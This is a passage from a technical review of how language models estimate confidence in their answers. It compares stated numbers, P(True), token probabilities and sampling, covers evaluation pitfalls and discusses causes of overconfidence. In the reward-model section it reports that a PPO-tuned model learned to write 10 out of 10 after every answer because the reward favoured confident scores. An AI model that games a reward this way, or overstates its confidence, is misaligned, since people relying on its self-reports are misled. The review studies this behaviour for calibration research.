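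Paying for a second call to reread the reasoning was less effective. On a subset of the tasks, Del and colleagues tested three prompts that asked for a confidence estimate in the same response as the answer and three that asked for it in a second call. The best second-call prompt had AUROCs of 0.738 in maths, 0.764 in science and 0.718 in the humanities, almost the same as the 0.732, 0.772 and 0.714 of the best same-response prompts. The second-call prompt that asked the model to look for hedging language in the reasoning was the worst of the six in every group.

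The three models Del and colleagues tested are open and of modest size. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tested larger models, two of them closed, and got weaker results for stated confidence. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older Llama 3.3 70B their own reasoning and asked for a confidence number from 0 to 100, using five responses per question. The median AUROC was 0.61 across 18 combinations of test, answering model and a second model that proposed candidate answers. Claude did best, with 0.78 on one set of medical questions, while Gemini was usually below 0.6 on medical and MMLU-Pro questions. The stated number added information to the other signals they measured in only six of the 18 combinations. The models had to answer without seeing the options and gave their numbers in a separate step, which may partly explain the difference from Del and colleagues' results.

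The same study reports a cheaper alternative to sampling, but its reported accuracy depends on already knowing the correct answers. The method combines the stated number with two other signals: how closely the text near the end of the reasoning resembles each candidate answer, and whether a list of candidates proposed by another model contains the right answer, which the study calls coverage. With four samples, the method had a median AUROC of 0.78 on six multiple-choice settings, compared with 0.71 for agreement among eight samples. The researchers put its cost at about half that of ten samples. However, the judge computes coverage by comparing the candidates with the benchmark's correct answer, which nobody has for a new question. Without coverage, the other two signals had a median AUROC of 0.69 across the 18 combinations.

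### Where P(True) loses to semantic entropy

None of these comparisons includes P(True), which has a mixed record against sampling. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) compared it with semantic entropy over ten samples, using four models and five sets of short questions covering trivia, reading passages, web searches, arithmetic and biomedicine. P(True) had the lower AUROC in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The table averages the results over the five question sets.

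| | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.740 | 0.538 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.815 | 0.667 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.789 | 0.656 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.801 | 0.717 |

The gap ranged from 0.028 for Gemma on trivia to 0.268 for Llama-2-7B-Chat on arithmetic word problems. Falcon's P(True) score on reading passages was 0.404, worse than guessing.

These are small models from 2023 and early 2024, and judging an answer seems to be harder for a model than repeating it. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better at checking answers. With the newer models that Tan and colleagues tested on trivia, semantic entropy did better only on errors that varied between samples. The models' age doesn't fully explain the results, since P(True) also ranked answers poorly for the recent reasoning model that Matta and colleagues tested.

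The short answers in these tests also favour semantic entropy. Raveendran and colleagues capped answers at 50 tokens, which made each sample cheap and the answers relatively easy to group by meaning. Their own method makes grouping cheaper still by replacing the entailment classifier with distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each answer. The average AUROC rose only from 0.786 to 0.791, and the researchers tuned two thresholds on labelled answers for every combination of model and question set. The method still needs all ten answers, so it reduces only the cost of grouping, which is smaller than the cost of generating the answers.

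In a broader comparison, no score that needs only one response was consistently best. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability of the answer's tokens with confidence phrases from "very low" to "very high". On TriviaQA, token probability was much better for GPT-4, with an AUROC of 0.789 against 0.552 for phrases given after step-by-step reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the phrases were better, at 0.658 against 0.547. The ranking also changed between question sets.

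GPT-5.2 was added later, but tested only with confidence expressed in phrases. Its AUROC was 0.595 on TriviaQA, 0.672 on TruthfulQA and 0.648 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When the model reasoned step by step first, its TruthfulQA AUROC fell to 0.290. These results include no sampling method, so they don't show whether sampling several answers from GPT-5.2 would have worked better.

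The marking may also have distorted the results. Abbasli and colleagues marked answers right or wrong using a 0.3 threshold on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the reference wording. GPT-4's average overlap on TriviaQA was 0.721 when it answered directly and 0.051 when it reasoned first. The drop is probably too large to be a real loss of accuracy. More likely, the longer answers overlapped less with the short reference answers, so the threshold marked many correct ones as wrong. An AUROC computed from those marks would partly measure answer length.

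### How ties change the ranking

Even when answers are graded correctly, the choice of summary metric can reverse a comparison. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on sorting texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. On the 872 film reviews, Qwen gave only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

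The scores were judged by the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots accuracy against the share of answers withheld. Withholding everything counts as 100% accuracy by convention. When many answers share one score, the curve has only a few measured points, and the evaluator must either join them with straight lines or draw steps, keeping accuracy level until the next usable cut-off.

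Model B from the earlier example gives all ten answers the same confidence, and six are right. No cut-off withholds some answers and keeps others, so the steps stay at 60% and the area is 0.60. A straight line from 60% with nothing withheld to 100% with everything withheld gives an area of 0.80, which credits the model with an extra 0.20 for a ranking it didn't make.

Steps can slightly underrate a good score that takes only a few values. Model C's area is 0.84 with steps and 0.92 with straight lines, while a system that withheld a random part of the tied 85% group would achieve about 0.91. But straight lines overrate a score most when a large group of answers shares the highest value, which is common when a few samples usually agree.

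The next table gives Qwen's results, averaged over four sets of texts. Cost is total tokens relative to a call that returns only the category. Consistency and the averaged numbers use four samples.

| | Cost | AUROC | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4.0× | 0.573 | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| One stated number | 1.7× | 0.661 | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Two guesses, each with a number | 2.3× | 0.689 | 0.757 | 0.731 |
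| Average of four stated numbers | 6.8× | 0.678 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Probability of the category's tokens | 1.0× | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Stated number, weighted by digit probabilities | 1.7× | 0.670 | not given | 0.736 |

When the curve's points are joined by steps instead of straight lines, consistency falls from first to last among the first five methods. For Claude, it falls from first to last of four, and its area drops from 0.814 to 0.703. Consistency is also last among the real methods for both models by AUROC, which doesn't depend on how the points are joined. In this test, asking for a single stated confidence was therefore cheaper and better than drawing four samples.

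Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the code behind several earlier studies and found that it joined the points on a curve with straight lines, or something close to them, to calculate the area underneath. Selective accuracy, which Tian and colleagues report, is the same kind of area, and a score from ten samples can take only ten values. If Tian and colleagues also used straight lines, part of the advantage of sampling for Claude 1 and Llama-2-70B-Chat could come from how the area was calculated. Stated confidence numbers have few distinct values too, so the size of any such effect is hard to guess.

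The cost multipliers for stated numbers are high because the task needs only short replies. Adding a number to a one-word category increased Qwen's token count by 70%, but by only 20% to 30% with reasoning switched on. The multipliers are only a rough guide to the bill because they count input and output tokens equally, while Gemini's output price is six times higher than its input price.

### Weighting the digits

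The last method in the table uses probabilities that a plain stated number throws away. When the model writes "95%", it has also given some probability to other digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues take the average digit in each position, weighted by probability:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit}=d) \;+\; \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

Suppose the model's probabilities for the first digit are 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8, and its probabilities for the second digit are 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0. The score is 90 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.8 = 91, while the plain method would record 95. Another answer with a stated confidence of 95% could score 94 or 88, so the two answers would no longer be tied.

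On the film reviews, weighting the digits increased the number of possible scores from eight to at least 630. With the plain numbers, withholding 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user had to move to the next available cut-off, which withheld 39.7%. With weighted digits, withholding 28.1% was enough.

The improvement comes mostly from finer cut-offs. AUROC rose by only 0.009, while the area with steps rose by 0.023 and matched the average of four stated numbers at a quarter of the cost. The method needs token probabilities, which many services don't provide. The formula is also an approximation, because the service shows the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit the model wrote. It has no place for a third digit either, so if the model gives some probability to "100" and writes it one digit at a time, the formula counts the initial 1 as ten.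 This lowers the score when the model leans towards 100.

### The prompt behind a token probability

A developer with access to token probabilities can also use the probability of the answer itself, without an extra call. Whether it is more accurate than the model's stated confidence depends on the text in front of the answer when the probability is read. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested this with five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model gave an answer and a confidence number in one response. They kept the answer, the number and the grade fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they read its token probability.

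The stated numbers had an average AUROC of 0.702, well above the 0.568 for token probabilities computed with only the question before the answer. Restoring the prompt that had produced the answer raised the token probabilities' AUROC to 0.757, above that of the stated numbers. This change reversed the AUROC ranking in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only cases in which the statistical evidence supported both rankings.

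The instruction matters more than its exact layout. Asking only for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough to put the token probabilities slightly ahead. A model given a bare question may be more likely to reply in a full sentence, so it gives a one-word answer a low probability even when that answer is correct. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. A developer who changes the prompt would have to set any cut-off again.

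The results also depend on which wording of the answer the evaluator scores. Under the original prompt, scoring the benchmark's reference answer instead of the words the model wrote lowered the token score by 0.458 on average and moved the gap in ECE between the two methods by 0.224. Stated confidence depends on wording too. On trivia, it was 0.114 higher for the benchmark's main spelling of a correct answer than for the first alternative spelling on its list. The main spelling matched the models' own correct answers much more often.

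This weakens the case for using a cheap stated number to check answers that come from somewhere else. When Kim and Kang supplied the correct answer, the models gave it only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The wrong answer scored higher in 22% of the pairs and the same in 46%. (The models also favoured their own wrong answers, a bias that extends beyond this experiment.)

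Token probabilities can lose their advantage when a model reasons before answering. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-32B, the AUROC of the category's token probability was 0.623 when the model answered directly and 0.529 when it reasoned first. The AUROC of its stated confidence hardly changed, at 0.661 and 0.659. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens have high probability whether or not the reasoning is correct. Kim and Kang tested models that didn't reason before answering, so their results may not carry over to models that do.

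### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compares all the methods on the same answers from current models at the same cost. An evaluator could do this with an open reasoning model that exposes its token probabilities and one or two leading closed models. Each model would answer each question ten times, stating its confidence as a number each time. The evaluator would then score one fixed answer per question with every method the service allows, including P(True) with and without reasoning, token probability, the stated confidence, agreement among two, four and eight samples, and agreement combined with stated confidence. Answers that need grouping by meaning would also get a semantic entropy score.

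When both methods rate the same fixed answer, the comparison leaves out the accuracy gained by taking a majority vote over repeated samples. A buyer may also want to pay for that gain, so the evaluator should report it separately.

The questions should include short facts, maths, law and answers of several sentences. The law questions would help test whether stated confidence numbers are still weak in that field. People should mark a sample of the answers to check the automatic marking. The evaluator should fix the prompts in advance, try at least two wordings of each, and plot AUROC against dollars spent. It would also help to report errors that the model repeats in all ten samples separately from errors that vary.

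The test needs many wrong answers. With an AUROC near 0.75 and 3,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.010 if 600 answers are wrong and 0.017 if only 150 are. Comparing scores on the same answers would reduce the uncertainty, but the evaluator would still have to choose questions harder than trivia, because a leading model gets so few trivia questions wrong.

At the May 2026 Gemini prices, generating ten answers of 1,500 tokens to each of 3,000 questions would cost $552 per model. The plain True/False calls would add less than $2. If two samples with stated confidence still beat a single stated confidence by 0.06 to 0.13, as they did for the three open models, the second answer would be worth paying for in most uses where mistakes are expensive. If the gap were 0.02, few developers would have reason to pay for a second answer. Marking the 3,000 answers carefully would probably cost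 more than generating them.

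## Why instruction-tuned models state scores that are too high

The most common fault of a model's stated confidence score is that it is too high. The size of the error depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Researchers have proposed several causes, including the rewards used in training, a model's bias towards its own answers, and imitation of how people talk. They have tested only some of these by changing the supposed cause and measuring what happens.

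### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI on six sets of questions. They preregistered their analyses. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time. Averaging the paper's results for the six sets, weighted by number of questions, gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. The exact levels are uncertain, but the gap is nine points either way.

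The average hides large differences between tests. The next table gives the results for each set, averaged over the 11 models.

| | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 59% | 84% |
| Judging a supplied answer, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% |
| Guessing a person's age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% |
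| School science (SciQ) | 96% | 91% |
| Reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test | 94% | 82% |

The models overstated their confidence by 25 points on the logic puzzles and understated it by 12 points on the reading questions. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect.

A test's difficulty depends on the model taking it. Four of the models (DeepSeek-R1, o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5) solved 95% to 97% of the logic puzzles and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven solved 37% on average and stated 78%. Michael and colleagues counted only the 86 of 230 puzzles that every model had answered in a readable format, but a 41-point gap is too large to attribute to that selection.

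The effect can occur without a general tendency to overstate confidence. A model that always states 85% confidence will be 45 points overconfident on a test where it gets 40% right and 10 points underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Any score that varies less with difficulty than accuracy does will produce the same pattern in a milder form. A single figure for a model's overconfidence therefore depends as much on the mix of questions as on the model.

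Tests differ in more than difficulty, and Michael and colleagues compared the tests only after seeing the results. They built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model has to guess their age at death and give the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US actuarial tables. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability was 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their stated probability was 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%.

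The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty, which they defined as one minus the best probability any guess could achieve. A slope of 0 means the model's confidence falls as much as the difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means its confidence hardly changes. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. The six chat models averaged 0.73 and the five reasoning models 0.17.

Some of the reasoning models may have relied on memorised actuarial tables. A check by another model found strong signs of this in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs, yet its slope was still only 0.18, so memorised tables can't explain the whole difference between reasoning and chat models.

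### Newer models

The 11 models date from mid-2025 or earlier. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found the same dependence on difficulty in another 12 models. Their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 20 points on standard tasks and 42 points on hard ones, and every model's gap was larger on the hard tasks. On the standard tasks, all 12 models also gave lower estimates of their success when asked about their ability than when asked about their confidence.

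The best recent models are well calibrated on some tests and not on others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100 on a question-answering test for AI agents. On the version with clean evidence, those answers had an average confidence of 98.5, but only 83% were right. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the same model's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy at spotting such portraits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the agent test and 5.7 points underconfident on the portraits. The worst model on the portraits, Llama 4 Maverick, was overconfident by 29 points.

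Some models now state scores that are too low. In the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. One kind was unanswerable by design, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On these questions, the better models stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing right among four options, although they guessed right more often than that. More reasoning also seemed to help up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

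Calibration errors are still large on hard technical work. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and higher values for every other model.

The largest gap between forecast and actual success comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). It made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't measure confidence in a finished answer. The model also chose the problems by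 its own scores, and when scores are noisy, selecting the high ones favors overestimates.

The forecasts were still informative. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the scores to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

### Rewards that favour a high score

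Developers often tune a base model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns to produce responses that people prefer. This usually relies on a reward model, a second model that learns from pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one people preferred. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the first model towards responses with high scores.

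Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, suspected that reward models rate answers higher simply for being confident. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line with a confidence score to each. Scores from 7 to 10 counted as high and 0 to 3 as low. They gave a reward model the same response twice, once with a high confidence score and once with a low one.

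The reward model consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the response was the better or the worse one of its pair, though this preference is reasonable only for the better one. When the worse response had a high score and the better one a low score, the reward model chose the worse response far more often than it had without scores. A model tuned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, can also rate responses, and it showed the same bias.

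They also used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, to compare two pairs of models from before and after preference training. The scores spread over much of the 0–10 scale before the training but were mostly at the top afterwards.

These two findings fit together, but they don't prove that one caused the other. Ordinary preference training seldom includes prompts that ask for a confidence score, so a reward model's taste for high scores has little to act on. Leng and colleagues' experiments with training are better evidence. Starting from an SFT version of Llama3-8B, they ran PPO in four ways:

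- **Plain.** None of the 20,480 training prompts asked for a confidence score.
- **With scores.** A quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the ordinary reward model rated the whole response, score included.
- **With scores and a retrained reward model.** The researchers first trained the reward model further, so that it preferred a high score on a good response and a low score on a bad one.
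- **With scores and an adjusted reward.** The ordinary reward model rated the response with the score removed, and a formula then raised or lowered the reward according to the score.

The table gives the averages over six question sets, with the models answering directly instead of reasoning first.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Plain PPO | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
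| PPO with scores | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Retrained reward model | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Adjusted reward | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

PPO with scores shows the effect of the bias when there are scores for it to act on. The model evidently learned to write 10 out of 10 after every answer. A model that does this has an ECE of exactly one minus its accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5. On school maths problems, this model's accuracy was 0.1046 and its ECE 0.8954, and on a test of counting objects the figures were 0.503 and 0.497. Each pair adds up to 1, and the AUROC was 0.5 on both tests. Only the reward treatment differs between this version and the two repaired ones, so comparing them tests the reward's effect.

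The results for plain PPO give the reward explanation less support. Leng and colleagues write that calibration was worse after PPO than after SFT, but for Llama3-8B the average ECE fell slightly, from 0.43 to 0.41. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and this limit rose only from 94% to 95%. Accuracy rose by more than that, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. The SFT model was already severely overconfident, so preference training can't be the only cause.

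The retrained reward model learned from four versions of each pair of responses. Writing R for the reward, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(R_{\text{good, high}}-R_{\text{good, low}}\bigr)-\ln\sigma\bigl(R_{\text{bad, low}}-R_{\text{bad, high}}\bigr)$$

where σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small only if the good response earns more with a high score and the bad response earns more with a low one.

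The adjusted reward works without retraining the reward model. If r̂ is the reward for the response without its score, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the model receives

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r}-\bar{r})\,(s-0.5)$$

Suppose a response earns one point more than the average. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward, and stating 20% subtracts 0.6. If the response earns one point less than the average, stating 90% subtracts 0.8 and stating 20% adds 0.6.

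Neither repair needs anyone to mark answers right or wrong. Both barely changed conversational ability. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the repaired versions of Llama3-8B scored 8.05 and 7.87, compared with 8.00 for plain PPO. On Mistral-7B, the repairs lowered the average ECE from 0.40 to 0.33 and 0.35.

However, the ranking of answers hardly changed. AUROC stayed between 0.54 and 0.56, so the repairs taught Llama3-8B to write lower numbers but did little to help it tell its correct answers from its mistakes. One reason may be that the bonus in the adjusted reward is linear in s, so a model does best by writing 100% when it expects an above-average reward and 0% when it expects a below-average one. Unlike the Brier loss in *ConfTuner*, the formula gives no incentive to write 70% for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. A reward model's score is also only a rough measure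 of whether a response is true.

### Answers presented as the model's own

The way a program asks for the confidence score can also inflate it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) studied this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They used six open models, a small and a large one from each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model has a base version and an instruction-tuned version. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question.

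To separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, the layout of user and assistant messages that tuned models expect, the researchers first ran each tuned model with and without that format and compared both results with the base model. They asked about each of the four options separately, including the three wrong ones, except when they read the probability of the option letters directly. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

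| | Probability of the option letter | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Tuned model, plain text | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tuned model, chat format | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Tuning accounts for most of the rise in every column, and the chat format adds a little more. This compares finished models before and after tuning, and each developer changed many things at once, so it can't show which change caused the rise.

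Tuning also destroys less than it appears to, because a base model can have a low ECE for P(True) without being able to tell right options from wrong ones. One option in four is right, so a model that gives every option 25% has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The small Gemma base model had an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.188, which is what near-constant scores of 25% would produce. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model, with an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.099, was telling right options from wrong ones.

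Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether the models favoured answers presented as their own. In one version, the conversation contained a question, an option presented as the model's reply, and a request for its confidence in that reply. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the same option, followed by the request for confidence.

The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The average rise was 16 points for P(True), 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for phrases. The researchers call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that a model treats the presence of an answer in its own reply as evidence that it had good grounds for giving it. In the MMLU experiment the answer's presence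 was not evidence of this, because the researchers had placed every option, right or wrong, in the model's reply.

Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should total 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's answers and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Presenting the options as the model's own answers therefore explains part of the excess, but much of it remains.

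The bias also appeared on school maths problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without the answer options, where average confidence rose by 8 to 20 points. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, gave its own answers 8 more points when confidence was measured with P(True), 11 more with percentages and 22 more with phrases.

The remedy is to show the model its answer as though the user had supplied it. To check the Jefferson answer, a program would start a new conversation with a single message that contains the question and "Thomas Jefferson" and asks how confident the model is that the answer is correct. This lowered ECE on MMLU by an average of 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. Subtracting these reductions from the chat-format figures in the table would leave about 0.19, 0.43 and 0.24. Phrases would then be better calibrated than they are in the base models,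 but P(True) and percentages would still be worse.

The remedy needs one short extra call, so it can't be used for a number written in the same response as the answer. Three-quarters of the options in the experiment were wrong, so almost any change that lowered confidence would have reduced the error. On an easy test, where models' scores are already too low, the same change could make calibration worse. In a plot of the two sets of scores against each other, right and wrong answers mostly overlapped, but some wrong options scored near zero when presented as the user's answer and up to 60% when presented as the model's. These options are the best sign that the remedy might improve the ranking of answers as well as the scale of the scores.

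The two prompts for stated percentages also differ in more than who gives the answer. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and the instruction before the question changes too. The experiment shows that all the changes together lower confidence, but not which one matters. In a related test on HaluEval, Michael and colleagues used a prompt that described each supplied answer as one the model had given earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96% for these answers, of which 52% were right. Ownership bias may have contributed, but the study had no version that attributed the answers to someone else.

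### Why an earlier study found stated numbers better calibrated

Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that a stated number was usually better calibrated than P(True). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for tuned models, with an ECE of 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for P(True). The two studies probably disagree mainly because they scored different answers.

Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model had chosen. Suppose a model gets 73% of its questions right, about the average for the six tuned models on MMLU, and states 90% confidence in every answer it is shown. On its chosen answers, the error is 0.90 − 0.73 = 0.17. If the evaluator asks the same model about all four options, only 25% of them are right and the error is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The measured error of 0.61 is close to this, which suggests that the real models also gave high percentages to options they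 would never have picked. P(True) did better because it gave more of the wrong options a low score.

Michael and colleagues also tested the two Llama 3.1 models but looked only at the preferred answer. In their tests, stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE than the probability of the answer's tokens. With all four options scored, the same models' stated percentages had an ECE of 0.51 and 0.41, against 0.17 and 0.11 for the probabilities of the option letters. The comparison isn't exact, because Michael and colleagues read the token probabilities after the model had reasoned its way to an answer, which raises them.

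The models may also explain some of the difference. Tian and colleagues relied mainly on large commercial models, while five of the six open models in the newer study have 30 billion parameters or fewer. Tian and colleagues also estimated P(True) by sampling, which gives a coarser value than reading the probability directly.

The evidence from Tian and colleagues is more relevant to a developer who wants a score for the answer a model has just given, because their set-up is closer to that use. Screening candidate answers from a search engine or from several models requires the model to reject wrong answers, and the percentages these open models state are nearly useless for that.

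### Imitation, training text and tests that reward guessing

Base models also state percentages that are too high, which preference training and ownership can't explain. In the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, base models had an average ECE of 0.39 for percentages and only 0.10 for P(True). The difference must come from writing the number out, and one possible cause is the text from which the models learned to write.

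Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people talk about confidence, and the rounding in newer data is consistent with this. People usually give confidence scores in multiples of five. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' scores were multiples of five, including every score from several models, as were 61% of the reasoning models' scores. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities that Michael and colleagues examined were multiples of five.

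This shows that models copy the form of human estimates, but it doesn't show that they copy human overconfidence. The hard–easy effect isn't evidence of copying either, since a noisy score will produce it even in a model that was never trained on human text. Testing imitation directly would require training a model on text with the expressions of certainty removed or changed, and none of these studies does that.

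Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source in the training text itself. They used open models whose developers have published the training data, mainly the OLMo family. Their method, TracVC, has three steps:

1. The model answers a question and states a probability that the answer is right.
2. A search engine finds ten training documents that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for confidence and the number.
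3. The program estimates how much each document influenced the number.

The estimate compares gradients, the directions in which training on a text would change the model's parameters. A document counts as influential if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the confidence statement. The program then pairs every document about the content with every document about confidence, and divides the number of pairs in which the content document is more influential by the number in which it is less influential. A ratio above 1 means that text about the subject influences the stated number more than text about confidence does.

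Over five question sets, the ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, 1.16 for OLMo-7B and 0.78 for OLMo2-13B. OLMo2-13B, the largest of the three, was the only one whose stated probabilities tended to be influenced more by text that merely contained words such as "confidence" than by text about the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth conclude that such a model may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

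The differences are modest. A ratio of 0.78 means the content documents won 44% of the comparisons, and a ratio of 1.42 means they won 59%. Another summary of the same data gives the opposite result, in which the content documents had more influence on average than the confidence documents even for OLMo2-13B. The search matches words rather than meaning, so it may miss relevant documents and pick up irrelevant ones.

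A larger gap in the argument is that the researchers didn't relate the ratio to overconfidence. They compared it with accuracy and found no significant correlation. Nor did they remove the documents and retrain a model to see whether its scores changed, which would be very expensive. TracVC therefore offers an estimate of where the number comes from, and the link from there to numbers that are too high remains a guess. (Work on the circuits that inflate confidence inside a finished model asks a different question, which is how the model produces the number.)

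The last explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation favour guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model optimised for such tests should always guess. Kalai and colleagues want the designers of the leading benchmarks to change the scoring instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

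The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model then writes "95%". A test that ignores the stated number gives the model no reason to write 95% instead of 10%. A model that learns to answer everything might also learn to sound like someone who knows the answer, but that is a conjecture about training that the scoring rule alone doesn't establish.

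The evidence is better for the weaker claim that a model's stated scores follow what training rewards. The Brier-score reward that Wang, Luo and colleagues used lowered ECE, as did the two repairs by Leng and colleagues, but none of these changes improved AUROC much. Rewards can therefore move the scale of the scores in either direction, and these experiments give no sign that a better scale makes the scores better at identifying wrong answers.

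## Whether the stated number reflects what the model has computed

Changing the reward or prompt can raise or lower a model's stated confidence, but that doesn't explain where the number comes from. The model may write "90%" because that is the usual thing to write after an answer, without assessing the answer. Or it may compute a usable estimate of whether it is right and report it badly. A developer should use another score, such as agreement between samples, in the first case, but may be able to correct the stated number in the second.

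Habit can't fully explain the numbers stated by the strongest recent models, since GPT-5.2's reached an AUROC of 0.88 in Dai and Wang's tests. Smaller instruction-tuned models often score close to 0.5. Their weights are public, so researchers can examine their internals.

### Four ways to look inside

At each layer, a model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers have used activations to study confidence in four ways:

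- A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts something, such as whether an answer is right. If it works on new questions, the information is there, although the model may not use it.
- Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations while the model runs. If the stated number moves, that direction affects it.
- Patching copies activations from one run into another to find out which of them carry an effect.
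- Ablation replaces a component's output, for example with its average, to see what the model can no longer do.

### A score stored just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied when a model works out its confidence, mainly using Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then more than a hundred tokens of instructions ending in a colon, after which the model chose a confidence phrase. The model might work out its confidence at the colon, just before writing it, or earlier, at the line break. A model's activations at one token depend only on the text up to that point, so whatever it computes at the line break can't be a response to the instructions that follow.

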